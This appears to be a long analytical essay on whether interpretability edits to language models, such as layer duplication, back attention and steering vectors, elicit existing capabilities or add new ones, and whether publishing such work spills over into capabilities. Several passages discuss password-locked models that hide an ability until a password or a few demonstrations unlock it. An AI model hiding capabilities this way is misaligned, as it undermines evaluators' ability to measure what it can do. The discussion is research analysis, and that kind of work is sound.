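Yu and colleagues also built a remedy that doesn't need an answer key to choose the layers for each question. In ordinary attention, a token gathers information from the same layer at its own and earlier positions. Back attention lets a low layer gather it from higher layers, after the model has already run once:

B = softmax((hW_Q)(HW_K)ᵀ / √d) (HW_V)W_O

Here h denotes the activations at the low layer, H the activations from that layer upwards, and d the width of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that set how much to take from each layer and position. The model adds B to h and runs again from the low layer. In the Mozart example, the trained version learned to send activations from layers 27–30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, the kind of route an experimenter might have chosen by hand.

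Back attention raised four models' accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions from 6.5–11.5% to 37–48%. But the four W matrices are new, and Yu and colleagues trained them on examples with answers. They put the matrices' size at 0.002% of Llama 3 8B's parameters, or about 160,000 numbers, which could store much more than a choice of route. Back attention is therefore no longer pure rerouting, which makes premise 1 doubtful again.

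Comparing the trained models with unedited ones also mixes the benefit of drawing on later layers with the benefit of training on the task. An arithmetic experiment by Yu and colleagues separates the two a little. They added back attention to a single layer of an older Llama model and trained it to add three numbers. Accuracy rose from 67% to 93% with back attention at layer 6, and the gain shrank steadily when they placed it at higher layers, where it had fewer later layers to draw on and fewer to rerun. Training alone would presumably have helped at those layers too, so the shrinking gain suggests that access to later layers matters.

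Among tiny transformers trained from scratch on sums, a one-layer model reached 84% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 94%. This is good evidence that running layers again can substitute for extra depth, at least when the network has been trained for it.

### Running a block of layers twice

Layer duplication runs some of a model's layers twice, without training or changing the weights. A five-layer model normally runs layers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With layers 3 and 4 duplicated, it runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, and this order is the same for every prompt. The second run is possible because each layer adds to a shared running sum, so the output of layer 4 is at least roughly the kind of input that layer 3 can take.

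The best-known case comes from *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), by the hobbyist David Noel Ng. He reports that repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B improved its scores on every benchmark of a public leaderboard for open models and took it to first place. Repeating too few layers, including just one, did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. He concludes that training produces distinct circuits that work only when the whole block of layers stays together.

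This tests premise 1 much more cleanly than back-patching does. Ng chose one block from a few thousand candidates and used it for the whole leaderboard, so his choice can't have contained the answers. He also says that sending later outputs into earlier layers usually does harm, so the search for a good block matters. A single block that beats the original on several benchmarks at once is hard to attribute to a lucky search, provided he didn't choose it by its scores on those benchmarks.

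Attempts to repeat the result on smaller models are less convincing. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) uses how much each layer changes the activations to predict which blocks of layers will help when repeated, then tests some of the predictions. In its most striking result, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on a reasoning test rose from 29.4% to 70.6% when layers 2–4 ran twice. Those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, and the other reported reasoning scores also match whole numbers of correct answers out of 17. If the test had 17 questions, the best of twelve blocks gained seven questions. The paper also takes the harm from repeating a slightly larger block as evidence that circuits have precise boundaries, but that harm would amount to one question.

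He also ran a broader test of 250 questions, of which 100 were GSM8K problems and the rest covered causal judgement, logical deduction and dates:

| Model | Original | With repeated block | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
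| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that duplication helps small models and harms those with 7 billion parameters or more. On a 250-question test, chance could easily produce changes of a few points, and only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than that. TinyLlama's starting score was about what guessing would earn on the multiple-choice questions. Mistral, which gained a lot on the short test, got 14 fewer answers right on the long one. The claim about size is also hard to reconcile with Ng's result, since his model was about ten times as large as the ones that got worse.

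### Extra reasoning or a cleaner answer

A real gain from duplicating layers might not come from an extra pass of reasoning. Ng describes models that get a sum almost right but leave off the last digit, swap two digits, or add a stray character that the scoring program can't read. A repeated block that made such slips rarer would raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic. He therefore gave partial credit on his own tests, but a leaderboard may not.

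Something similar seems to have affected Panuganti's original scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60%, about ten points more than the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, even though the larger versions do much better on GSM8K than the smaller ones when the prompt includes worked examples. His program marked an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in the output, with an additional check for numbers on GSM8K, so the score could depend on the wording and length of a model's output. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain of 12 answers may have come from partly undoing whatever lowered its original score.

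Repetition might also help by disrupting something harmful, such as the pull towards an intermediate answer that Yu and colleagues found. An experimenter could test this by replacing the second run of the block with a random change of the same size to the activations. She could also compare questions that need one, two and three steps. An extra pass of reasoning should help more on questions that need more steps, while a fix to the answer's format should help about equally on all of them.

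The best evidence that repeating layers can add useful computation comes from models that grew deeper during training. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), Kapl, Angelis and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Some had their full depth from the start. Others began shallow, and the researchers added depth during training by copying layers in the middle and letting the copies' weights change independently. Both kinds ended up with the same architecture and number of parameters, and neither was trained to run any layer twice.

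Kapl and colleagues then repeated a block of four middle layers while the models ran. On a word-copying task, this multiplied the grown models' accuracy by up to two, but it rarely helped the ordinary model. Most of the gain came from the first repetition. Accuracy usually peaked at two repetitions, and further ones often lowered it. They found the same broad difference between the models on other simple tasks, such as following a chain of assignments like a = 3, c = a to find the value of c.

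Repetition helped the grown models but not the ordinary one, which suggests that the grown models had layers suited to running again because those layers had started as copies of their neighbours. If repetition worked by breaking a bad habit or tidying the model's answers, it should have helped the ordinary model too. Both kinds of model also saw five worked examples, which should have made the answer format clear. The edit used something that training had put there, as the image edits did in Park and colleagues' diffusion models.

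An ordinary model can acquire some of this through training. When Kapl and colleagues repeated a middle block during the last 15% of training, the ordinary model scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.6% after the same training without repetition. The grown model's score rose from 13.3% to 17.4%. These gains are small and required changes to the weights, so they don't show that rerouting activations without further training would help a finished model as much.

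## Whether the distinction between eliciting and adding survives

According to premise 4, an intervention that supplies nothing only elicits a capability. If joining two skills counts as supplying nothing, a model already has every capability that someone could build from its skills, and it is hard to say what a model could lack.

### Everything is elicited, or everything is new

If a model already has every capability that someone could build from its parts, then all training is elicitation. Every computer program is built from simple operations, and a neural network can multiply and add before any training. Training only changes the numbers it multiplies and adds.

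Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model to do something it couldn't do before. They turned an old puzzle game, in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, into a programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle. Reinforcement learning needs some success to reward, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. They then rewarded only complete solutions. After about 450 steps with almost no success, the model's score jumped, and the model eventually solved every puzzle.

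The prompt lists the language's few instructions, and every solution is an arrangement of them. If having the instructions were enough to count as having the capability, the model would have counted as able to solve these puzzles even while it failed 128 times in a row.

Calling a capability new whenever a model does something it has never seen would be too broad, because every unusual prompt would then add one. Probably no training text contains a sonnet about a dispute over a lighthouse's drains, but nobody would say that asking for one gives the model a new ability.

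Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimated how often this happens. They asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic, such as sewing, that showed several skills at once, such as metaphor and a particular form of argument. The number of ways to choose k skills from N is:

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. To estimate how many combinations appear in training text, they used the following product:

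(share of sentences showing a skill)ᵏ × (share on a topic) × (number of sentences)

Estimates from a large public dataset suggest that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that there are at most 50 billion sentences. Multiplying the number of sentences by the topic's frequency and by the frequency of each of five skills gives about 0.07, so the text should contain no more than about 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations it was tested on. Even if it succeeded on every combination in its training text, more than a third of its successes must have been on combinations it had never seen. With six skills, the text should contain no more than about 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%.

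This calculation assumes that skills appear independently, an assumption that was checked only for pairs of skills. Some kinds of writing use many rhetorical devices together, so the real number of combinations in training text could be higher. GPT-4's training text is also secret. Still, it is very likely that GPT-4 often combined skills in ways that were absent from its training text, and it did so in response to ordinary prompts.

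A useful distinction between eliciting and adding has to count some combinations of a model's skills as things it can already do, and others as things it can't do yet. The difference could depend on whether the model can combine the skills itself. If a model can lack that ability, Premise 4 is doubtful.

### Evidence that models learn to join skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 conference paper, that joining skills is a skill that models can learn. They used functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat it. A model has the skill f if it can work out f(x) when given x.

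Yuan and colleagues report that a model that already knew f and g could learn unseen combinations g(f(x)) through reinforcement learning. The improvement extended to chains of more than two functions, though training hadn't included any. It also carried over to a different task when the model knew that task's basic skills, even if it had never practised combining them. According to a summary of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, this is a "transferable meta-skill" that supervised fine-tuning didn't teach.

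*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task to compare practice on single skills with practice on combinations. The task had 24 string functions and ten "routing mechanisms", which determine what each step receives. For example, the third step might receive only the first step's output, or the outputs of both earlier steps.

They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-step problems. Starting from that model, they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single modules or three-step problems. They then tested each version on four-step combinations that it hadn't seen:

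| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single modules | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

A low score on four-step problems doesn't prove that a model is bad at joining steps. If it gets each step right half the time, independently, it will get all four right only one time in 16. This probably explains much of the low 4.8% score. Reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points, so the fine-tuned model got at most 56.3% of them right. At that accuracy, independent errors would limit it to about 10% on four-step problems.

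The gap between 14.8% and 42.6% is better evidence. Kong and colleagues say that training on combinations made models about as accurate on single functions as training on those functions directly. If so, the two trained models differed mainly in how well they could combine functions.

They also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage, along with every problem that used them. Adding these functions back as isolated exercises didn't help much on longer chains, but adding problems that combined them with other functions restored much of the lost performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

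There is some evidence of a joining problem in ordinary mathematics too. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) linked pairs of problems by making a number in one depend on the answer to the other. Accuracy fell by 19.7 points in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15.4 points in another. The two models had solved 81.5% and 88.5% of the separate problems on every attempt, so their average accuracy was at least that high. If both halves of a linked problem were equally hard and errors were independent, linking should have lowered accuracy by at most about 15 and 10 points. The remaining 5 points or so could come from difficulty joining the problems or from faults in some of the linked problems, which a language model wrote.

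### Separate skills that fail to combine

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each skill separately. Accuracy on counting shapes in rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, and accuracy on pattern matching rose from 6% to 22%. Accuracy on problems that required both skills in a pair rose by only about 6 points in most cases, and sometimes didn't rise at all. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank substantially when they replaced either skill with a similar one.

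These failures may come from missing mathematics rather than an inability to join skills, because Sun, Hu and colleagues chose problems that a model couldn't solve by applying one skill after the other. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that looks for shared real roots will find none. It needs to know that polynomials can have common divisors with no real roots, which neither exercise teaches. By contrast, g(f(x)) only requires passing a result from one step to the next.

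The coding experiments in *RL Grokking Recipe* had the opposite result. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems came in six kinds, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. On combinations it hadn't seen, such as gravity and a moving container together, the trained model wrote fully correct programs 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training.

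They attribute the difference from *OMEGA* to how the skills are combined. A program can often combine two features by merging the code for each, while the mathematics problems required new reasoning steps. Another possibility is that the model already knew how to merge code from reading many programs with several parts, and lacked only the individual parts. Under either explanation, a model's failure to combine skills in one field is weak evidence about whether it can combine them in another.

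*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. It reports an experiment with chains of small problems in finite-field arithmetic, which uses a limited set of numbers. Reinforcement learning made models much better at chains of three to five parts if they had already seen two-part chains during fine-tuning. Models that had learned only the individual skills didn't improve at all under the same reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges this conflict and concludes that at least some practice at combining skills seems necessary in its setting.

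One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen things a model sometimes does. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model joins the skills properly, and let r₁ and r₀ be the success rates of attempts with and without the join. Among successful attempts, the share with the join exceeds p by:

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / (p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀)

Suppose a model joins the skills in 1% of its attempts, and half of these succeed, while 10% of its other attempts succeed. Then the model joins the skills in 4.8% of its successful attempts. Training on the successful attempts therefore makes the model join the skills more often, and repeating the training can raise the rate further. But if the model never joins the skills, there is nothing to strengthen. A model that has never seen a chain of problems may join the skills so rarely at first that it gets no useful rewards.

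### Whether one successful join supplies the general skill

An edit could make one connection between a model's skills without giving it the general ability to connect them. Similarly, if a guide tells a tourist which train to take and where to change, she can cross a city without learning to plan a journey herself.

A model can't learn every combination of skills separately, because 100 skills can form 10 billion different five-step chains, so it needs a general ability to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies two things that matter for this ability: recognising that a task is a combination, and matching each basic skill to the right step.

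In most of the editing experiments, the matching came from the experimenters, an answer key or a second model. These edits may have joined skills in particular cases, but that isn't evidence that the edited model became good at joining them.

A good test of the general ability to combine skills would use new skills as well as new combinations. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes such a test for fine-tuning. The experimenters trained a model on texts that combined up to three skills, then tested it on combinations of up to five, including skills left out of training. To test an edit, an experimenter would choose it using some pairs of skills and then apply it unchanged to other pairs. A repeated block of layers or a constant steering vector could be tested this way, because neither requires a new choice for each question.

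A model that has learned to combine skills may still be better at some arrangements than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it divided one two-number expression by another, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. Both arrangements use the same four arithmetic operations, but the second requires the model to write the division sign before it has worked out what to divide by.

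So an edit can supply a missing connection between a model's skills without supplying the skills themselves. If "supplies nothing" in premise 4 means supplying no new facts or basic skills, the premise is false of such an edit. If it also means supplying no connections, the premise is more plausible but doesn't apply to it. There are four ways to respond to the claim that such cases erase the distinction between eliciting and adding.

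### Treating the distinction as a matter of degree

Perhaps eliciting and adding are two ends of a scale, and we can place an intervention on it by measuring how many bits of information it contributes. The more bits it contributes, the closer it is to adding.

Countdown is an example of a capability between the two ends. Park and colleagues removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, from the training set. Before training, the model could write expressions of this form but very rarely wrote them for the right puzzles, even with many more attempts. After training on other puzzles, it learned to use them where they were needed. It seems arbitrary to say that the untrained model either had this ability or lacked it. Identifying a successful attempt would take about 10 bits if the model wrote the right expression once in 1,000 attempts, and 2 bits if it did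 so once in four.

But a simple count of bits can be lower for adding new information than for eliciting an ability the model already has. A random four-digit PIN takes only about 13 bits to specify, yet a model can't know it unless someone supplies it. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover a locked ability that the model already had on multiple-choice questions.

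Comparing the bits supplied with the bits gained fixes this. Supplying a new PIN takes 13 bits and reduces the model's uncertainty by 13 bits, so the model contributes nothing. A hundred unrelated PINs would take a hundred times as many bits. But if a 20-bit edit saves 3 bits on each of 1,000 unrelated questions, almost all of the 3,000 bits saved must come from the model. Excess description length allows a similar comparison for fine-tuning.

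This ratio classifies nearly every combination as elicited, because a combination takes few bits to specify and might then answer any number of questions. That comes close to saying that a model already has any capability someone could build from its parts. A scale can show that an edit contributed only 20 bits, but not whether the model could have done the task without them.

### Comparing the edit with baseline access

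Another response is that an edit adds a capability only if it lets the model do something that baseline access to the unedited model does not. This handles both sides of the dilemma well. An unusual prompt adds no capability, because prompts are part of baseline access, but training on the robot-sorting puzzles probably did add one, because 128 attempts at each puzzle had failed before training.

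It also gives a way to test whether reinforcement learning merely makes a model's existing good answers more common. If it does, the model from before that training should catch up when given enough attempts. According to a summary of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the gap between the two models shrank with more attempts on some easy problems but widened dramatically on difficult ones.

However, baseline access depends on the user as well as the model. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, programs that run a model many times and manage what it sees. One harness keeps a long document outside the prompt and lets the model write code that sends short pieces to fresh copies of itself. After training on short tasks, a model in this harness could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, generally better than the same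 kind of model trained without a harness.

Suppose an edit lets a model answer questions about very long documents, and no prompt does. The edit then counts as adding a capability. If someone later writes a harness that lets the unedited model answer those questions, the same edit will count only as eliciting the capability, though neither the model nor the edit has changed. The harness also does some of the work of combining skills, so including it in baseline access credits the model with that work.

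Experimenters can avoid much of this by specifying the baseline, such as four worked examples and fifty samples. The result then shows what an edit adds beyond that baseline. That is often what people want to know, but it doesn't show whether the model already had the capability.

### Keeping the distinction only for components

One could instead say that the distinction between eliciting and adding applies to individual facts and skills but not to combinations of them. A model either knows that Yoko Ono married John Lennon or it doesn't, and teaching this fact to a model that doesn't know it adds something. But if a model knows both facts needed for a two-hop question and fails to combine them, there may be no correct answer to whether it already has the ability to do so.

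This fits our uncertainty about combinations, but it requires a list of components. Looking up a spouse is itself a composite, since the model has to recognise a name, find the right fact about that person and put it into words. Each of these steps consists of smaller ones. If the distinction doesn't apply to composites, it may not apply to any capability.

Training can also leave skills tied to particular combinations. In one of Kong and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model solved 83% of the three-step combinations it had practised but only 22% of new ones. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 98% and 55%. We can't tell from these scores whether the fine-tuned model had the functions but lacked the ability to join them, or had the functions only in familiar sequences.

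This response may also set composites aside too early. If joining skills is itself a skill, as the string experiments suggest, it can be one of the components. A model that knows f and g and is good at joining then already has g(f(x)), even if nobody has asked for it, while a model that can't join them doesn't have it yet.

### Replacing the distinction with changes in performance

The last option is to drop the distinction between eliciting and adding, and report only how much an edit changes the model's performance under stated conditions. This requires no theory of what it means to have a capability. It still requires a sensible baseline, since a weak one made Sinii and colleagues' gain look much larger than it was.

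Even with a fair starting point, equal gains can mean different things. Two models might each score 20% on a programming test and 80% after an intervention, though one could already program when given a password and the other learned from thousands of new lessons. Someone with a copy of the original locked model can probably recover its ability with the password or a few demonstrations, while someone with a copy of the other original model would have to teach it to program. This difference matters when deciding whether to publish the original weights, but the change from 20% to 80% doesn't reveal it.

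The interventions also have different effects on other tasks. Unlocking a general programming ability should help with many problems outside the test, while teaching a model a PIN changes one answer. We could measure this difference by testing the model on more tasks, but to predict it, we would need to know what the model could already do.

### Five cases compared

Here is how the four responses apply to a locked model, three kinds of edit, and a model that someone has trained to remember a new PIN. For the matter of degree, I compare the bits supplied with the improvement:

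| Case | Matter of degree | Baseline access | Components only | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model given its password | Elicited | Elicited, if users know the password | Elicited | Large gain across the hidden skill |
| Summed function vectors | Mostly elicited | Possibly added for capitals, no gain for French | Skills elicited, no verdict on the combination | +28 points on capitals and −39 on French, compared with ten examples |
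| Timed reasoning vectors | Mixed, as the timing can carry hundreds of bits | Mostly elicited for word problems, unknown for competition problems | Steps elicited, no verdict on their order | 61.1% to 81.8% on competition problems for one 32-billion-parameter model |
| Back-patching | Unclear, as the choice of layers can supply 9–12 bits per question | Elicited, as two prompts get the answer | Facts elicited, no verdict on the joint answer | 32–66% of failed questions repaired, using the answer key |
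| Newly taught PIN | Added | Added | Added | One answer goes from a guess to correct |

The three responses that keep the distinction agree that the password and PIN cases differ, even though some cases between them are difficult. The password model already had the skill and needed only a signal to use it, whereas the PIN model could have produced the right number only by luck.

The verdicts differ most for combinations of skills. Back-patching is clearly elicitation when judged by what users could already get from the model, but unclear when judged by how many bits of information the edit contributed. Both verdicts can be right. Summed function vectors show the opposite pattern for capitals. The edit contributed little information but beat ten worked examples, so it may have given users something that prompting couldn't.

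Baseline access can also give a strange result for the locked model. If someone doesn't know the password, it may be that no prompt they try elicits the hidden skill. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations would then seem to add a skill that the model had all along. So I think baseline access is better as a test of what an edit gives its users than as a definition of which skills a model has.

### What is wrong with the four-premise argument

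The argument needs all four premises to be true of the same edit, with their terms keeping the same meaning throughout. For summed function vectors, the experimenter chose which skills to combine. If that counts as supplying a procedure, premise 1 is false. If it doesn't, the edit could have supplied a missing connection without supplying any "knowledge or procedure", and premise 4 is false. The argument seems to work only if we count the connection as something the model gained but not as something the edit supplied.

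Rerouting is a harder case, because a fixed route needn't specify which skills to join. Suppose one route, chosen in advance, let a model reliably answer two-hop questions in a single pass. If the model could already answer them in writing, the edit is like the drug for mental arithmetic. It adds only the one-pass ability, by running some of the layers a second time. Premise 4 therefore doesn't apply to that ability, even though the edit supplied no facts. For the argument to show a contradiction, an edit must both add and only elicit the same capability under the same conditions, and none of these experiments has produced such an edit.

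## Judging capability spillover from interpretability research

Publishing an edit that improves a model can increase what people can do with AI even if the edit only elicits abilities the model already had, so researchers can't rule out such an increase by showing that the abilities were already there. Similarly, someone who publishes the combination to a safe lets other people take out money that was already inside. Malicious code does the same damage whether the model that wrote it always had the ability or learned it recently.

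Eliciting a latent capability can be more worrying than teaching a new one. Donoway and colleagues point out that elicitation may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources might manage it. Teaching a new capability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. By this reasoning, the fact that a capability was already in the model is a reason to take more care over publishing.

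### What is right about the defence

An edit that only elicits existing skills can't take a model beyond what its training made possible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates roughly this kind of limit. It groups models by the computing power used in their initial training, then estimates the score that the best versions reach after further training. That score rises consistently with computing power, although the original models' scores often don't.

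This supports the view that elicited gains have a limit, but the estimated limit reflects only what developers have achieved so far. Further training can also teach new skills, so the estimate doesn't separate those from skills the model already had. Because the limit rises with computing power, a technique that brings out little in today's models might bring out more in next year's.

The defence is also right that elicited gains can sometimes be achieved by simpler means. For example, Sinii and colleagues got most of a last-layer vector's improvement by adding one word to the prompt. People learned more from the published vector about how the model works than about how to get better answers from it.

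### A counterfactual test

To estimate spillover, we have to compare what people can do after a piece of research with what they could have done without it. For a representation edit, this takes four steps:

1. Compare the edited model with the unedited one at equal cost, giving the unedited model the best available prompt, room to write out its reasoning, repeated sampling and fine-tuning.
2. Ask who can apply the edit.
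3. Ask whether it works on new tasks and on stronger models.
4. Ask whether the finding guides how people train later models.

A comparison at equal compute has to include the search for the edit. Panuganti says finding a good block of layers to repeat takes 7–25 hours on a GPU for each model, and claims to predict one in under five minutes on a CPU. Either amount is negligible when spread over a million questions. Repeating three layers of a 32-layer model then adds about 9% to the compute for each token. Back-patching takes far more compute if the experimenter has to search again for every question.

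Fine-tuning is an important comparison when judging spillover. Most edits require access to a model's activations, and people who have that access usually have the weights too, so they could fine-tune the model instead. People who use a model only through a company's website can do neither. Turner and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with fine-tuning because they were interested in lighter methods, which is reasonable for someone choosing a convenient tool.

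The same experiments show how a gain can shrink on a newer model. Steering reduced the average toxicity score of text from OPT, an older model, from 0.134 to 0.112. In Llama 3, it reduced the score only from 0.114 to 0.108. Someone using OPT could therefore have got nearly all of steering's benefit by switching to the unedited Llama 3. (Toxicity is a tendency and not a capability, but the same comparison applies to both.)

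An edit that nobody uses can still affect capabilities if it helps developers decide how to train models. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeats layers mainly to study how a finished model refines its activations, and reports "modest but consistent accuracy gains". Kapl and colleagues trained models with the repetition in place. They tried repeating each of six four-layer blocks and found that the best ones were usually in the middle of the network, so they used a middle block in their main experiments. A finding like this could help someone build a better model even if a good prompt works better than the original edit.

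### Measuring a gain in training compute

A gain of 10 points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of 5 points on a programming test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such gains into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as better prompts or teaching the model to use a web browser.

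Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without an enhancement and p* with it. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is:

CEG = C′ / C

In a hypothetical example, an unedited model scores 40% with a bare prompt, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points for models in its family. An edit raises the score to 50%. Getting those 10 points from more training would take 10^(10/20), or about 3.2, times the compute, so the CEG is 3.2.

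But suppose a prompt with worked examples raises the unedited model's score to 46%, and the edited model still scores 50% with the same prompt. The prompt alone has a CEG of 10^(6/20), or about 2. For someone who already uses good prompts, the edit adds a CEG of 10^(4/20), or about 1.6. This second figure is the one that matters for spillover, provided that sampling and fine-tuning at the same cost do no better than the prompt.

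Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading AI companies regularly find improvements of this kind. He estimates that many are worth about 1.2 times the compute, some about 2 times and a few about 10 times. A 1.6-times gain on one benchmark would therefore be unremarkable, especially since a company's improvements to training may help with many tasks.

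Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5. Putting worked examples in the prompt had a CEG above 26 on one set of language tests, and asking the model to think step by step had a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks. Users can do both with baseline access, without editing the model's representations.

Later estimates for reasoning models are similar. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of about 9 from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its reasoning model o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Part of that gain comes from o1 writing much longer answers, which makes each use more expensive.

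CEG can also give absurd results. In their survey, Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on scientific text combined with majority voting. They consider some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. If extra training hardly improves a score, even a small gain from another method will look equivalent to a vast amount of compute. An enhancement's CEG may also differ between small and large models, so a figure from a 1-billion-parameter model may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

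### Three methods under the test

The table applies the four steps to back-patching, the reasoning vectors timed by a second model, and layer duplication:

| | Back-patching | Timed reasoning vectors | Layer duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over cheaper methods | None, since two prompts answer every failed question tested | Small on GSM8K compared with worked examples, unknown on harder problems | Unclear, since poor answer formatting may explain some of it |
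| Who can apply it | Anyone with the weights, but choosing the layers took an answer key | Anyone with the weights of both models | Anyone with the weights |
| New tasks and stronger models | No evidence for a fixed pair of layers | Works across several models, with less recovery in the larger ones trained by reinforcement learning | Gains reported at 72 billion parameters, but losses in two models of about 7 billion |
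| Use in later training | No direct evidence | Possible, if models mainly need to learn timing | Some evidence from small models trained with repeated layers |
| Main thing unmeasured | Accuracy with layers chosen in advance | Worked examples and sampling on the same competition problems | Best prompt and sampling at equal cost |

Back-patching has no CEG yet because the formula requires the accuracy of a single edited model, which Biran and colleagues didn't measure. Their finding about where models look up facts might eventually influence model design, but that spillover would come from the explanation, not the edit.

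The hybrid that Venhoff and colleagues built needs a reasoning model to time its steering vectors. Anyone who can run the hybrid therefore already has that reasoning model, which is nearly always better on its own, so the hybrid gives its users almost no new capability. The idea behind it could still matter if it leads to cheaper ways of training a base model to reason.

Layer duplication is the most serious candidate for spillover, because the same block of layers can be used for every question and the edit is easy to make. Panuganti did it with llama.cpp, free software that runs models on ordinary computers. But the best block differs from model to model. He cites layers 7–9 for one 32-billion-parameter model and layers 12–14 for a 24-billion-parameter one. No known rule connects the two, so each new model needs its own search or prediction.

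A recent replication shows why the comparison with a good prompt should come first. Earlier in 2026, Li and colleagues introduced a router, a small network that selects which blocks of layers to skip or repeat for each question. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found that under the original conditions, the router improved scores only by repairing the format of the model's answers. A single fixed arrangement of layers did this better. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the router's first choice in all six models was the ordinary order of layers.

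Some of the effect survived the better prompt. Together, a small set of fixed arrangements still solved far more questions than the ordinary order did, but none of the trained routers could pick a better arrangement for each question. Without a way to choose, five arrangements give five candidate answers, so the fair comparison is with five samples from the unedited model. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the arrangements also depended on the position of the correct answer rather than its content, which makes a real gain in reasoning less likely.

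### Whether to publish

H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design, made the argument about publishing interpretability research more pressing. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, people working on AI safety were worried about H3 as a capability advance that had come from interpretability.

One reason to publish is that if nobody yet understands models well enough to make them safe, many people need to build on each other's results, and newcomers need to be able to read them. Publication also exposes mistakes. Li and colleagues described their search so incompletely that Westerhoff and colleagues had to reconstruct it. If nobody had checked the router, it would still appear to improve reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues published their own code and every arrangement of layers they found.

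The case against publishing interpretability research is that nobody can take a finding back once it is public, and most people who read machine learning research want to make models more capable. Interpretability may also become more useful for both safety and capabilities, because the understanding that helps one person detect deception in a model could help another design a better one. Harmless early papers would then be a poor guide to the effects of later ones.

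That record is disputed. In the same comment, the writer says that other researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances, but that none of these, as far as the writer knew, had contributed to the best models. The writer calls this weak evidence, because so few capability advances of any kind last and a single lasting one could have a very large effect. Even if each finding had a 6% chance of leading to a major advance, fifty findings in a row would lead to none about 5% of the time.

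By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the close study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability, since this essay includes informal analysis by people trying to fix their models. The two sides also disagree about aims. The essay urges researchers to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement", so it treats better models as a goal of the research, while people worried about spillover treat them as a drawback.

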